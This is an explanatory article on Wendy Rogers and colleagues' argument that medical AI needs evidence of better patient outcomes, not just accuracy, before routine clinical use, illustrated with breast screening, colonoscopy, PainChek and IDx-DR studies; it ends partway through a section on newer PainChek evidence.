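# Wendy Rogers on the evidence medical AI needs before clinical use

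## What evidence Wendy Rogers asks for

Wendy Rogers, an Australian clinical ethicist, and her co-authors argue that accurate detection of disease is not enough to justify bringing a medical AI system into routine care. They first want evidence that fewer patients die or fall ill when clinicians use the system, or that patients do about as well at lower cost. The fullest statement of this view is in *The ethical, legal and social implications of using artificial intelligence systems*, a 2020 review of AI in breast cancer care by Stacy Carter, Rogers and colleagues. They write that health services should not adopt algorithms on accuracy figures alone and that "data about outcomes should be required, even though this will slow implementation". Carter is the first author, and the other five include specialists in computing, law, public health and breast screening.

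Rogers is professor of clinical ethics at Macquarie University in Sydney. According to AIMed's short online profile *Wendy Rogers*, she has worked in bioethics for over 25 years, with research on surgical innovation, organ donation and overdiagnosis (diagnosing a condition that would never have harmed the person if left undetected). She has also co-chaired the safety, quality and ethics program of the Australian Alliance on AI in Healthcare. The testing procedure that she and her co-authors recommend for AI comes from her work on surgery.

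### Accuracy and outcomes

Diagnostic accuracy is how often a test's results agree with those of an accepted reference test. Researchers usually report it as sensitivity, the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. The reference test may be a biopsy or the judgment of human experts. If it is the experts' judgment, a sensitivity of 90% means only that the system agreed with them on nine in ten of the cases they called diseased. A case that the experts missed and the system caught counts as the system's mistake.

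Good study results can be a poor guide to ordinary practice. Carter and colleagues cite a review of AI for breast screening in which most studies were small and used old images, and more than a quarter of the mammograms showed cancer. Screening finds cancer in only 0.5% to 0.8% of the women who attend. Suppose a system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Among 10,000 mammograms of which a quarter show cancer, it correctly flags 2,250 and wrongly flags 750, so three-quarters of its flags are correct. Among 10,000 women at a screening clinic, 60 of whom have cancer, it correctly flags 54 and wrongly flags 994, so only about one in twenty of its flags is correct.

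A patient outcome is what happens to the patient, such as death, illness, loss of sight, pain or a change in quality of life. Accuracy figures do not measure it. Measuring outcomes generally requires a prospective study, which enrols patients first and then records what happens to them. A randomised trial is a prospective study that assigns people or clinics by chance to the new method or to usual care, so that any difference between the groups probably comes from the method.

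Rogers and her co-authors also distinguish efficacy (whether an intervention works under study conditions) from effectiveness (whether it works in ordinary practice). A tool that works in a study can still perform poorly in a clinic with older scanners, busier staff or a different mix of patients.

### The position in the 2020 paper

Carter and colleagues start from evidence-based medicine, the practice of basing care on the best available research about what helps patients. They infer from it that any new technology should reduce illness and death, or deliver similar health outcomes more efficiently or cheaply, or both. A system that reads mammograms no better than a radiologist could therefore qualify if it saved money and the women did equally well, but showing that they did equally well would still require outcome data.

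Carter and colleagues write that over the past half century, health services have tended to adopt new tests based on how well the tests perform rather than on evidence that they improve outcomes. They connect this habit with the late recognition of overdiagnosis in cancer screening. They also write that reports on deep learning were following the same path, with many comparisons of AI against expert clinicians and few clinical trials.

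The gap between efficacy and effectiveness leads to a second rule, that no algorithm should go directly into clinical practice. Developers should first prove it step by step in research-only settings. Algorithms that perform well in one place commonly fail in another, so Carter and colleagues also want testing in each new context before use in patient care. They do not settle how much testing each new hospital must do. Repeating a full outcome study at every site would be impractical for most systems. The more workable reading is that a hospital can use outcome evidence from elsewhere if it checks that the system performs locally as it did in the study.

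Carter and colleagues' main argument for accepting the delay is that a health system may struggle to undo the adoption of an AI product once it has built its routines around it, so the checking should come first. An obvious objection is that delay also harms patients if the product works. Carter and colleagues concede that their rule slows adoption but don't estimate how much the slowdown would harm patients. The harm surely differs between a tool that duplicates a radiologist's work and one that serves people who now get no examination at all.

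In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence clinical applications*, Rogers, Draper and Carter (2021) add that developers should have to show better health outcomes or greater efficiency than existing care, because new interventions tend to cost more than the ones they replace. They also say studies should include patient-reported outcome measures, which record patients' own accounts of their health and quality of life, because a result that matters to a developer may not matter to the patient.

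### Whom the evidence leaves out

Rogers worked on evidence-based medicine before she wrote about AI. In the 2020 paper, Carter and colleagues write that both healthcare and evidence-based medicine are biased against disadvantaged groups, partly because research includes too few of their members. An algorithm that learns from healthcare records will reinforce this bias unless people deliberately counter it. They add that AI recommendations could replace clinical guidelines and have the same ethical problems.

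This makes the demand for outcome data stricter. A study may find fewer deaths on average even if the system does nothing for one group of women, or harms them, so Carter and colleagues ask evaluators to look for systematically different effects in different groups. A trial large enough to detect a benefit overall is often too small to detect one in a minority, so looking for these differences requires larger studies, or studies that deliberately recruit the people whom earlier research left out.

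### The IDEAL framework

For the stepwise route, Carter and colleagues recommend a model such as IDEAL (idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study). IDEAL grew out of meetings at Balliol College, Oxford, between 2007 and 2009. Surgery had no agreed sequence of tests like the one for new drugs, and surgeons had widely adopted techniques and devices that later proved harmful.

Rogers co-authored the framework's main revision, *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation* (Hirst, Philippou and colleagues, 2019). The revision added ethical guidance for every stage, based on a companion analysis, *Ethical issues across the IDEAL stages of surgical innovation* (Rogers, Hutchison and McNair, 2019). Some of that guidance resembles the later demands on AI. Surgeons must report failures so that others do not repeat them on new patients. By the exploration stage, the patients in a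 study should reflect the population that stands to benefit, and the data should cover outcomes that matter to patients.

Carter and colleagues give IDEAL a single sentence and do not explain how to apply it to software. The experts who revised IDEAL in 2019 had decided against widening the original framework, but they welcomed attempts by others. In *From scanner to scalpel*, Saini, Jassar and colleagues (2026) have since tried to extend it to AI in radiology and neurosurgery. Rogers is not among them, so the details below are their reading of IDEAL, not hers. Their worked example is a program that outlines a glioma, a type of brain tumour, on a scan to help surgeons plan an operation.

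At the idea stage, the developers name the clinical need, the users and how the program's output is supposed to benefit the patient. For the glioma program, they must state how the outline would change the surgical plan and which errors at the tumour's edge would be unacceptable. Before they tune the model, they set the thresholds for continuing or stopping. They also show on stored data that the concept works.

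The development stage corresponds to the point in surgery when a new operation is stable enough for others to repeat. Developers use separate data for training, tuning and final testing, record every version, and then freeze the model. Most accuracy studies belong to this stage. Saini and colleagues judge that research on glioma outlining often stops at one of the first two stages despite high benchmark scores.

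Exploration begins when clinicians use the output on real patients, at a growing number of sites and with human oversight. The researchers record how long surgeons take to approve an outline, how often they correct or override it, whether plans change and whether anyone is harmed. In surgery, researchers also use this stage to prepare for a randomised trial by deciding which patients to enrol, what to compare and which outcome to measure.

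The assessment stage is the only one in which researchers compare the new method with current practice on a scale large enough to detect a difference. For the glioma program, the candidate outcomes include how much of the tumour surgeons remove, new neurological damage and quality of life. The evidence that Rogers and her co-authors ask for comes mainly from this stage, which is also where a randomised trial belongs.

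The next stage is long-term study, with registries that track late harms, falling performance and changes in use. Unlike an operation, software can be altered overnight by its vendor, so Saini and colleagues would send each major update back to the appropriate earlier stage.

Hirst and colleagues place the first four stages under research ethics rules and treat the fifth as routine practice. Together with the rule that no algorithm should go directly into practice, this suggests that under the 2020 paper, hospitals may use an unproven system on patients within a study, but may not use it routinely until it has been compared with existing care.

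### Silent trials

Researchers can run a silent trial after developing a system on stored data and before its first live use. In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) define a silent trial as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting that does not affect patient care. The system processes each new patient's data as it arrives, but the clinicians treating that patient do not see the result. Saini and colleagues put this step at the end of development, where feasible.

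In one such trial, reported in *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. They scored it by the area under the curve, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model had scored 0.90 in development but scored 0.50 in the silent trial, so doctors would have received predictions no better than chance if the hospital had gone straight to live use. The team traced the drop to changes in the infants' ages, in which kidney had the obstruction and in the format of the images. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

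However, teams vary hugely in how they run silent trials and what they measure, the reviewers report in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some teams used metrics with no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines exist, so a hospital that hears of a successful silent trial should ask where it took place and what the team counted as success. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review, wants silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI tools.

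Even an exemplary silent trial cannot meet the demand for outcome data. Because nobody acts on the output, the trial cannot affect how patients fare. It does work well as the local check that the 2020 paper calls for in each new setting.

Carter and colleagues suggest a different cautious first step for breast screening. The clinic keeps its human readers, adds the AI and reveals the AI's decision only after the readers have recorded their own. This protects the readers from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. Unlike in a silent trial, the AI's output can influence care, so researchers can begin to track benefits and harms.

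### Whether a randomised trial is always necessary

None of these papers requires a randomised trial in every case. Carter and colleagues regret the shortage of clinical trials that measure outcomes, but they require only outcome data and stepwise proof. Hirst and colleagues call for a randomised trial "where feasible". They accept designs that randomise whole clinics or move clinics to the new method at staggered dates. Where randomisation is not possible, they allow a controlled interrupted time series, which follows an outcome before and after the change and compares it with a group that did not change. They also allow observational studies that adjust statistically for differences between patients who did and did not get the new treatment.

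They give an example of how hard it can be to choose a trial's main outcome. A study at 20 centres followed women who chose among three treatments for uterine fibroids. Complications and early recovery differed so much between the treatments that a randomised trial could not reasonably use them as its main outcomes. Quality of life at six months differed so little that a trial measuring it would have needed an enormous number of women. The remaining possible outcome was whether the fibroids came back.

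Rogers has applied the same flexibility to AI. When Rogers, Draper and Carter examined IDx-DR, a system that screens for diabetic eye disease, they accepted a non-randomised study as proof of efficacy. They objected that nobody had shown an effect on loss of sight. A well-controlled study without randomisation could in principle show such an effect.

In 2022 the same three authors published a letter, *Reports of new healthcare AI interventions should include systematic ethical evaluations*, which extends their demands to what researchers publish about a new system. How large the benefit must be is harder to settle. In 2021 they wrote that someone should specify thresholds, for instance for reduced illness or death, and that how to develop them was an open question that patients and the public should help to answer. Until someone sets those thresholds, two hospitals could reach opposite decisions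 from the same trial and both claim to have followed the standard.

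## Why better detection may not help patients

Finding a disease earlier helps a patient only if the disease would have done harm and earlier treatment improves the outcome. Screening also finds disease that would never have done harm, a problem called overdiagnosis. Rogers published on overdiagnosis several years before she wrote about AI, and it is a large part of the 2020 paper's case against relying on accuracy.

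### Overdiagnosis

Doctors and campaigners have used the word "overdiagnosis" loosely. Carter, Rogers and colleagues (2015), in *The challenge of overdiagnosis begins with its definition*, proposed limiting it to cases in which a person, typically without symptoms, receives a diagnosis that brings no net benefit. They suggested "too much medicine" for the wider worry about needless tests, drugs and labels. Rogers and Mintzker (2016), in *Getting clearer on overdiagnosis*, narrowed the definition to diagnoses that fail to help because the condition is not a harmful disease in that person.

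An overdiagnosed cancer is a real cancer that would never have troubled the patient. A pathologist who examines the biopsy will confirm it, and the woman goes through fear and surgery without any benefit. Overdiagnosis differs from a false positive, where more tests show that the woman has no cancer.

Carter and colleagues used thyroid cancer as their example in 2015. Diagnoses in the United States rose from 3.6 per 100,000 people in 1973 to 11.6 in 2009, as doctors began scanning people without symptoms and finding lumps as small as 2 mm. Thyroid removals rose by 60% in ten years, but the death rate stayed level, which suggests that the extra diagnoses and operations weren't saving lives.

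Rogers and Mintzker describe two ways overdiagnosis happens. In misclassification overdiagnosis, experts set the threshold for a disease so low that many people without harmful disease are diagnosed with it, as with chronic kidney disease. In maldetection overdiagnosis, a gold-standard test exists, but nobody can tell harmful cases from harmless ones at the time of diagnosis. Thyroid cancer is their example, and breast cancer also fits. Researchers can estimate what share of breast cancers in a population are overdiagnosed, but clinicians generally can't tell which women have them.

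Experts can correct misclassification by moving the threshold. Maldetection is harder for AI developers to correct, because the reference test is also positive for harmless cancers. A system with perfect sensitivity and specificity would find every harmless cancer in the population, and its developers would record each one as a success.

### Two ways a good detection figure can mislead

In the 2020 paper, Carter and colleagues thought AI developers were repeating the mistake of earlier screening programs by aiming for more accurate detection, "much like early mammographic systems". They wrote that only deliberate design choices would change this aim.

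False positives are the easier problem to spot. In the earlier example of a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only about one in twenty flags was correct at a screening clinic. A clinic can discover this within months and adjust. With 98.5% specificity and the same sensitivity, the system would wrongly flag 149 of 10,000 women instead of 994, and about 27% of its flags would be correct.

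Overdiagnosis takes years to show up. Suppose, again as an illustration, that AI raises the number of cancers found at screening from 50 to 60 per 10,000 women, and that without AI, another 20 of those women would be diagnosed with breast cancer over the following years.

| Cancers per 10,000 women | Without AI | With AI, if the extra ten are dangerous | With AI, if the extra ten are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
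| Found at screening | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Found later | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 70 | 80 |

The two AI columns look the same on the day of screening. If the ten extra cancers are dangerous, those women would otherwise have come back later with symptoms, so later diagnoses fall by ten. If the cancers are harmless, later diagnoses stay the same and ten women have had treatment they didn't need. A real result would probably be a mixture, and only follow-up of both groups can show which column it is closer to. Even a total of 70 wouldn't prove that anyone lived longer, because some cancers kill at the same age however early doctors find them.

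### The MASAI trial

Since 2020, researchers in Sweden have run the kind of comparison this argument requires. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to the European standard, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists decided whom to call back.

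In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000 women. False positives barely differed, at 772 and 765, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The radiologists helped keep false positives low by calling back only 39% of the women whom the program had placed in its highest risk category.

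Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, which means they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The extra invasive cancers were mostly 20 mm or smaller and had not reached the lymph nodes, but they included ten triple-negative cancers, which tend to be aggressive. The AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers than the control group, which is reassuring because that type adds most clearly to overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues concede that nine extra intermediate-grade in situ cancers might add to overdiagnosis.

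A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, took the small, node-negative invasive cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That seems premature, because small, node-negative cancers include both dangerous ones caught early and ones that were never going to spread. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, and grade I cancers usually grow slowly.

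The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and it did. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), though these comparisons were descriptive.

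ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives absolute numbers, which allow a rough comparison with the table above. Doctors diagnosed 420 women in the AI group and 355 in the control group with screening or interval cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, and the drop in interval cancers offsets only 11 of them. Two years is too short to tell whether the other 65 are cancers that would have surfaced in the control group at the next screening round or later, or are harmless.

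The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% doesn't show whether patients benefited either. If screening had found 65 more harmless cancers in the control group, sensitivity there would have risen to about 78% without helping any of the women.

Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the three MASAI analyses had breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint, so the effect of AI on both is unknown. The MASAI researchers did not record ethnicity, so they cannot check for differences between ethnic groups, as Rogers and her co-authors want evaluators to do. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants to follow the same women through further screening rounds and to study costs.

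MASAI comes closest to meeting the 2020 standard on efficiency. Radiologists did far less reading, interval cancers were no more common within the trial's margin, and false positives were about as common in both groups. The efficiency case would weaken if most of the extra cancers found with AI proved harmless, because the reduced workload would then have come with unnecessary treatment for women in the AI group.

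Health services are going ahead before the answer is known. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started to use AI-supported screening. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England launched its own trial in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women over three years. The trial's stated aim is to find out whether AI tools improve early detection. It could also provide evidence on overdiagnosis, but only if researchers follow the women for much longer than three years.

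### Breast screening in New South Wales

BreastScreen NSW, the public screening service in Rogers's state, adopted the AI software Lunit Insight MMG based on an accuracy study. It was the first population-based screening program in Australia to use such software, according to NSW Health's *BreastScreen NSW introduces machine reading technology in an Australian first* (2024). BreastScreen NSW's *New machine reading technology* (2024) cites a growing population and a shortage of radiologists as the reasons.

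The service first used the software on selected images from women aged 50 to 59, and a year later extended it to everyone attending for the first time. In *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage*, Rough (2026) explains that the software replaces one of the two radiologists who used to read each scan independently, and women cannot opt out.

The accuracy study was retrospective and was designed to have the software reread about 658,000 past examinations. BreastScreen NSW describes the results as comparable to its existing process. Carter and colleagues said this type of evidence should not be enough by itself. It is still better than most accuracy evidence because it came from the service's own screening population, not from a dataset with a disproportionate number of cancers. The Swedish MASAI researchers tested a different product in a different role,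 so their results can't supply the missing evidence.

The service has since released some results in the NSW Government's *BreastScreen NSW expands machine reading to all women*. The software had read more than 19,000 images and detected more than 130 cancers, and the service predicted that about 500 fewer women, or 20%, would need to return for further tests by the end of 2025. Fewer callbacks benefit patients by reducing biopsies and worry. But we can learn little from the count of 130 cancers, because the announcement doesn't include how many of them two radiologists would have found.

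In South Australia, BreastScreen SA chose a stronger design. It randomly assigns women either to the current process or to a reading by one doctor and an AI program. The study's stated aim is still to find out whether the new arrangement is as accurate as the old one.

### Polyps in colonoscopy

Trials of AI in colonoscopy have the same limitation. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for and remove adenomas, benign growths that sometimes turn into cancer. The software marks possible adenomas on the live video. Researchers usually judge it by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

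Sánchez describes two randomised trials. In one, with 685 patients, the software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. In the other, with 1,058 patients, the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. The gain in the smaller trial came mainly from finding growths under 10 mm, most of which would never become cancer. Neither trial measured how many patients developed bowel cancer or died of it.

Medical researchers relied on quick substitute measures long before AI. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 18% of randomised diabetes trials used an outcome important to patients as their main measure.

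In 2025 a guideline panel convened by *The BMJ* made a weak recommendation against routine use of the software. The panel expected at most a small and uncertain effect on bowel cancer, while more patients would need repeat colonoscopies. Unlike the breast screening services, the panel gave more weight to the missing data on patient outcomes than to the detection rate.

Routine use may also cause harm that short trials miss. In a study that Sánchez cites, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced it. The researchers only compared the periods before and after, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

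### When accuracy is enough

Outcome trials are slow, and some new tests don't need them. Lord, Irwig and Simes made the main methodological case for this in a 2006 paper on when sensitivity and specificity are enough to evaluate a test. A diagnosis helps a patient mostly by leading to treatment, and doctors know the treatment works from earlier trials in patients diagnosed with the existing test. If a new test finds the same patients, those trial results still apply, and the new test only has to match the old one's accuracy and be safer, cheaper or less prone to false alarms. If it finds additional patients, the results may not apply to those patients, because the trials did not include people like them and their disease may be milder.

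Software that takes over one of two readings can meet this condition, as can software that reduces callbacks without missing cancers. BreastScreen NSW's use of AI is close to this type. However, researchers would have to compare the results cancer by cancer, because the totals could be equal even if the software missed ten aggressive cancers and found ten harmless ones instead. The MASAI method fails the condition because it found 29% more cancers, and polyp detection fails it for the same reason. Eye screening by IDx-DR, one of the two products Rogers and her co-authors examined, looks closer to meeting it, provided the patients it refers then get treatment.

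Accuracy matters most when it is measured for clinicians and software working together in live use. ICT&Health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* describes a British evaluation in which AI lowered recall rates on past images from one group of women. When the researchers ran it on current cases at 12 London sites, it initially recalled more women than the human readers, and the researchers had to adjust its thresholds. Sánchez also cites experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion.

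Lord, Irwig and Simes's argument suggests that the 2020 demand for outcome data is too broad. A hospital that wants AI to do the same job with fewer staff could reasonably rely on a good study of the AI's accuracy in live use, plus the existing evidence on treatment. If the vendor promotes its product as finding more disease, the hospital should ask what happened to the patients with the extra diagnoses.

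### Whether AI could reduce overdiagnosis

Extra detection would be much less worrying if AI could tell which cancers were harmless. In 2020, Carter and colleagues suggested that a system trained on images, pathology, genetic data and clinical records might one day distinguish dangerous breast cancers from overdiagnosed ones.

To learn to tell harmful cancers from harmless ones, the system would need examples of both with reliable labels. Few exist, because doctors treat nearly every cancer they find and so rarely learn what it would have done untreated. The 2020 paper offers two partial solutions. Developers could use autopsies of people who died of other causes with an undetected breast cancer, although those cancers may differ from the ones that screening overdiagnoses. They could also use records from trials in which doctors monitor low-risk cancers instead of treating them. Such trials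 could supply better labels, but only for cancers that doctors already consider safe enough to watch.

A 2025 review, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, is more optimistic about AI, but much of its evidence concerns false positives. In Denmark's program, AI-assisted reading cut the false-positive rate from 2.39% to 1.63%. It also raised detection from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens and increased the share of tumours no bigger than 1 cm. The additional small tumours could mean more overdiagnosis, even though false positives fell.

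### General-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, which can work through almost any written case, can also be accurate without helping patients. In a 2026 commentary in *Science*, Ashley Hopkins and Erik Cornelisse of Flinders University discuss research in which reasoning models matched or beat experienced doctors on diagnostic cases. They still want success to be measured by better patient outcomes, according to Flinders University's *Medical AI moving faster than safety checks*. A written case leaves out much of a doctor's job, such as examining the patient and learning about their circumstances.

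A good model may not even improve the doctor's diagnosis. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. The scores are out of date, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and today's models are far stronger, but even then the model did much better than the doctors and access to it barely helped them.

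Medical AI could also lead to something like overdiagnosis. A model that suggests more possible diseases will include the right one more often, but it may also lead to more healthy people having scans and biopsies. A score for correct diagnoses wouldn't measure that harm.

Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found no other randomised trial of AI in open-ended diagnosis. The trial discussed above used written cases, so it could not measure patient outcomes. Sánchez was the only reviewer, chose studies by judgment and may have missed some. A trial that met Rogers's standard would randomly assign clinics to work with or without a model, then count missed diagnoses, unnecessary procedures and deaths.

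## How two approved products measured up

Rogers, Heather Draper and Stacy Carter applied their standard to two products that clinicians were already using. PainChek is a phone app that scores pain in people who can't describe it, mainly those with severe dementia. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides, without a doctor, whether the patient should see a specialist. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence clinical applications*, they found good evidence that IDx-DR detects the disease, weak evidence that PainChek measures pain, and no evidence that either product improves patients' health.

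Rogers, Draper and Carter worked from public documents up to 30 March 2020: published studies, regulators' records, company websites, a press report and a YouTube video. Rogers analysed both products, and Draper and Carter analysed one each. The two analysts for each product wrote separate memos, compared them and settled their differences. A hospital could do the same before buying a product. The method's weakness is that it misses any data a company hasn't published.

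The paper covers 12 issues, and most of them come down to six questions. The answers below are as of March 2020.

| Question | PainChek | IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|
| What does the maker claim? | The app "intelligently" automates pain assessment | It brings specialist-level eye diagnosis to primary care |
| How does it work? | AI checks 9 facial signs and a carer checks 33 other signs | AI reads four retinal photographs |
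| Who was studied? | At most 40 people per study | 900 people in the main study, over 3,000 in two later ones |
| What was measured? | Agreement with an older pain scale | Agreement with expert readers |
| Who paid? | The company, for every paper but the first | The company, for all three studies |
| What is missing? | Any effect on pain management | Any effect on sight, cost or access |

### PainChek in 2020

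The carer takes a short video of the resident's face, and the software looks for movements such as a lowered brow or a wrinkled nose. The carer then answers yes or no to questions about the resident's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and physical condition. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 means mild pain, 12 to 15 means moderate pain, and 16 or above means severe pain.

Rogers and her co-authors could not find out how much each item counted. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, have since explained that each item adds one point, so the AI can contribute at most nine of the 42. If the carer ticks nothing, nine points are enough for a score of "mild pain" but not "moderate". This supports the 2021 complaint that the slogan "Intelligent Pain Assessment" oversold the AI. Rogers and her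 co-authors worried that such claims make carers who don't use the product seem out of date.

The developers had compared the app with the Abbey Pain Scale, a paper questionnaire. Scores on the two tools tended to rise and fall together, and different raters gave similar scores. But most raters already knew the app and the residents, and nobody hid the residents' diagnoses or treatment from them, so their expectations could have shaped the scores. The Abbey scale was also an awkward comparison, because the developers had built the app to overcome its limitations. They had not reported testing the app on people without dementia, who could have said whether they were in pain.

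The app's developers, Atee, Hoti and Hughes, argue in *A Technical Note on the PainChek™ System* (2018) that automated face reading and yes-or-no questions make scoring depend less on the carer's judgment. That could make scores more consistent, but they could still be wrong.

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration approved PainChek in 2017 in its lowest risk class, which also covers tongue depressors. In 2019 the federal government granted A$5 million for its use in aged care, with A$4.4 million for 100,000 licences and the rest for training materials and reports. At that point nobody had published data showing that PainChek led to better pain relief for residents.

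### IDx-DR in 2020

Fewer than half of people with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations, and those whose eye disease is detected late can lose their sight. IDx-DR lets a primary care clinic do the examination itself. An operator with four hours' training takes two photographs of each retina. One algorithm checks the quality of the photographs, and a second checks for the signs a specialist would look for, such as small haemorrhages. Within a minute, the system recommends either seeing a specialist or being screened again in a year.

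In the main study, published in 2018, each participant had a second examination by independent photographers, who dilated the pupils and took a fuller set of images. Three experienced readers graded those images without seeing the AI's results. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and failed to get usable images from about 4% of patients.

Several of the researchers worked for the company, owned shares in it or held patents. But a contract research firm ran the study, and another outside firm locked the software and kept the results from the company until the trial ended. The PainChek papers reported no such safeguards. A buyer who learns that the maker paid for a study should ask what stopped the maker from influencing the result.

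Rogers and her co-authors also point out that IDx-DR doesn't look for glaucoma or macular degeneration, so a patient with one of these diseases could go home falsely reassured. That patient would be worse off than if a specialist had examined them, but perhaps no worse off than if no one had.

### Whether accuracy is proof of efficacy

The 2021 paper credits the IDx-DR research with "proof of efficacy", although the research measured accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own demand for outcome data.

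The problem here is what the researchers measured, and the distinction between efficacy and effectiveness doesn't resolve it. That distinction separates study conditions from ordinary practice, but a study can measure accuracy or loss of sight in either setting.

Rogers and her co-authors tie efficacy to achieving a product's goals, so whether IDx-DR has proven efficacy depends on its goal. If the goal is to detect eye disease, the 2018 study is good evidence of efficacy. But they describe the ultimate goal as fewer cases of blindness. The study showed neither efficacy nor effectiveness by that standard, so "proof of accuracy" would have been the better phrase.

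The developers have a different answer. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, describe the 2018 study as testing the system against "a prognostic standard, i.e., patient outcome". Michael Abràmoff, who led the 2018 study and has financial ties to the company, is a co-author. They mean that a grade predicts what will happen to the patient, because the expert readers used a grading standard from major studies of diabetic eye disease.

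This is a reasonable argument for trusting the test, and it resembles Lord, Irwig and Simes's case for sometimes relying on accuracy. But the 2018 study did not follow its 900 participants to see who lost their sight, so "patient outcome" is a loose description of its standard.

### IDx-DR since 2020

The product is now called LumineticsCore. Its maker reports that over 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), and has accepted legal liability for the accuracy of its diagnoses. Rogers and her co-authors had found no information on liability by the time they finished collecting documents.

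The best new evidence is on access. Wolf and colleagues ran a randomised trial called ACCESS with 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. Half had an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic, and the others got a referral to an eye care provider and education about why it mattered. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the control group. A rate near 100% was almost guaranteed, because the AI group had the examination during the study visit. But the trial still shows how much difference it can make to spare patients a second appointment, which is the product's main selling point.

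The AI flagged 25 of the 81 people in its group, and 16 of those 25 (64%) then saw an eye care provider. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the control group, but the comparison is uneven because the 25 had just heard that they might have eye disease, while the control group had only a routine referral.

A retina specialist later reviewed the AI group's images and estimated a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%. Those figures imply that about ten of the 25 had the disease and 15 did not. In the control group, none of the 18 people who completed an examination had it. If the disease was about as common in both groups, the control group had roughly ten undetected cases. But the trial did not measure whether finding the disease earlier protected anyone's sight. US regulators also had not cleared the system for people that young.

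Evidence on adults is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a 2025 review, includes a US study in which IDx-DR assisted human graders. Of the patients screened this way, 35.5% had follow-up within three months, against 12% of the comparison group. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A randomised trial in Rwanda, described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025), tested whether faster results increase attendance. Among patients whom an AI system had flagged, 51.5% of those who got the result immediately attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader.

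In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) used IDx-DR in ordinary practice on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre, without dilating their pupils. Sensitivity was 90.2% among patients with analysable images, but only 52.7% among all patients. The system rejected a quarter of patients because of image quality, and another 8% lacked a full set of images.

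The lower figure overstates the system's danger. The researchers' numbers imply that of 313 patients with disease serious enough to refer, IDx-DR flagged 165, wrongly cleared 18 and gave no result for 130. A clinic would send those 130 to a specialist anyway, so about 6% of the patients with serious disease would have gone home falsely reassured. The main problem is workload, since 900 of the 1,716 patients would still have needed a specialist. Much of the difference from the 2018 results probably arose because the 2018 protocol allowed staff to dilate the pupils if the first photographs failed, so a clinic that plans to skip dilation should not expect to match them.

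The access gap has therefore closed for young people at a specialist diabetes clinic, but not for every setting. Wolf and colleagues cite their own earlier work as showing savings for patients and caregivers, which aren't the same as savings for a health service. The largest gap remains because none of these studies measured loss of sight. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a review from June 2026, likewise found that most research on AI eye screening measures accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

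### PainChek since 2020

Newer studies have fixed several weaknesses in the early evidence for PainChek. Sampson and colleagues, who work at London universities and hospitals, not for the company, tested the app on 63 hospital patients with dementia. Two raters scored patients separately, and their total scores correlated well (0.71 at rest and 0.82 after movement, where 1 is perfect).

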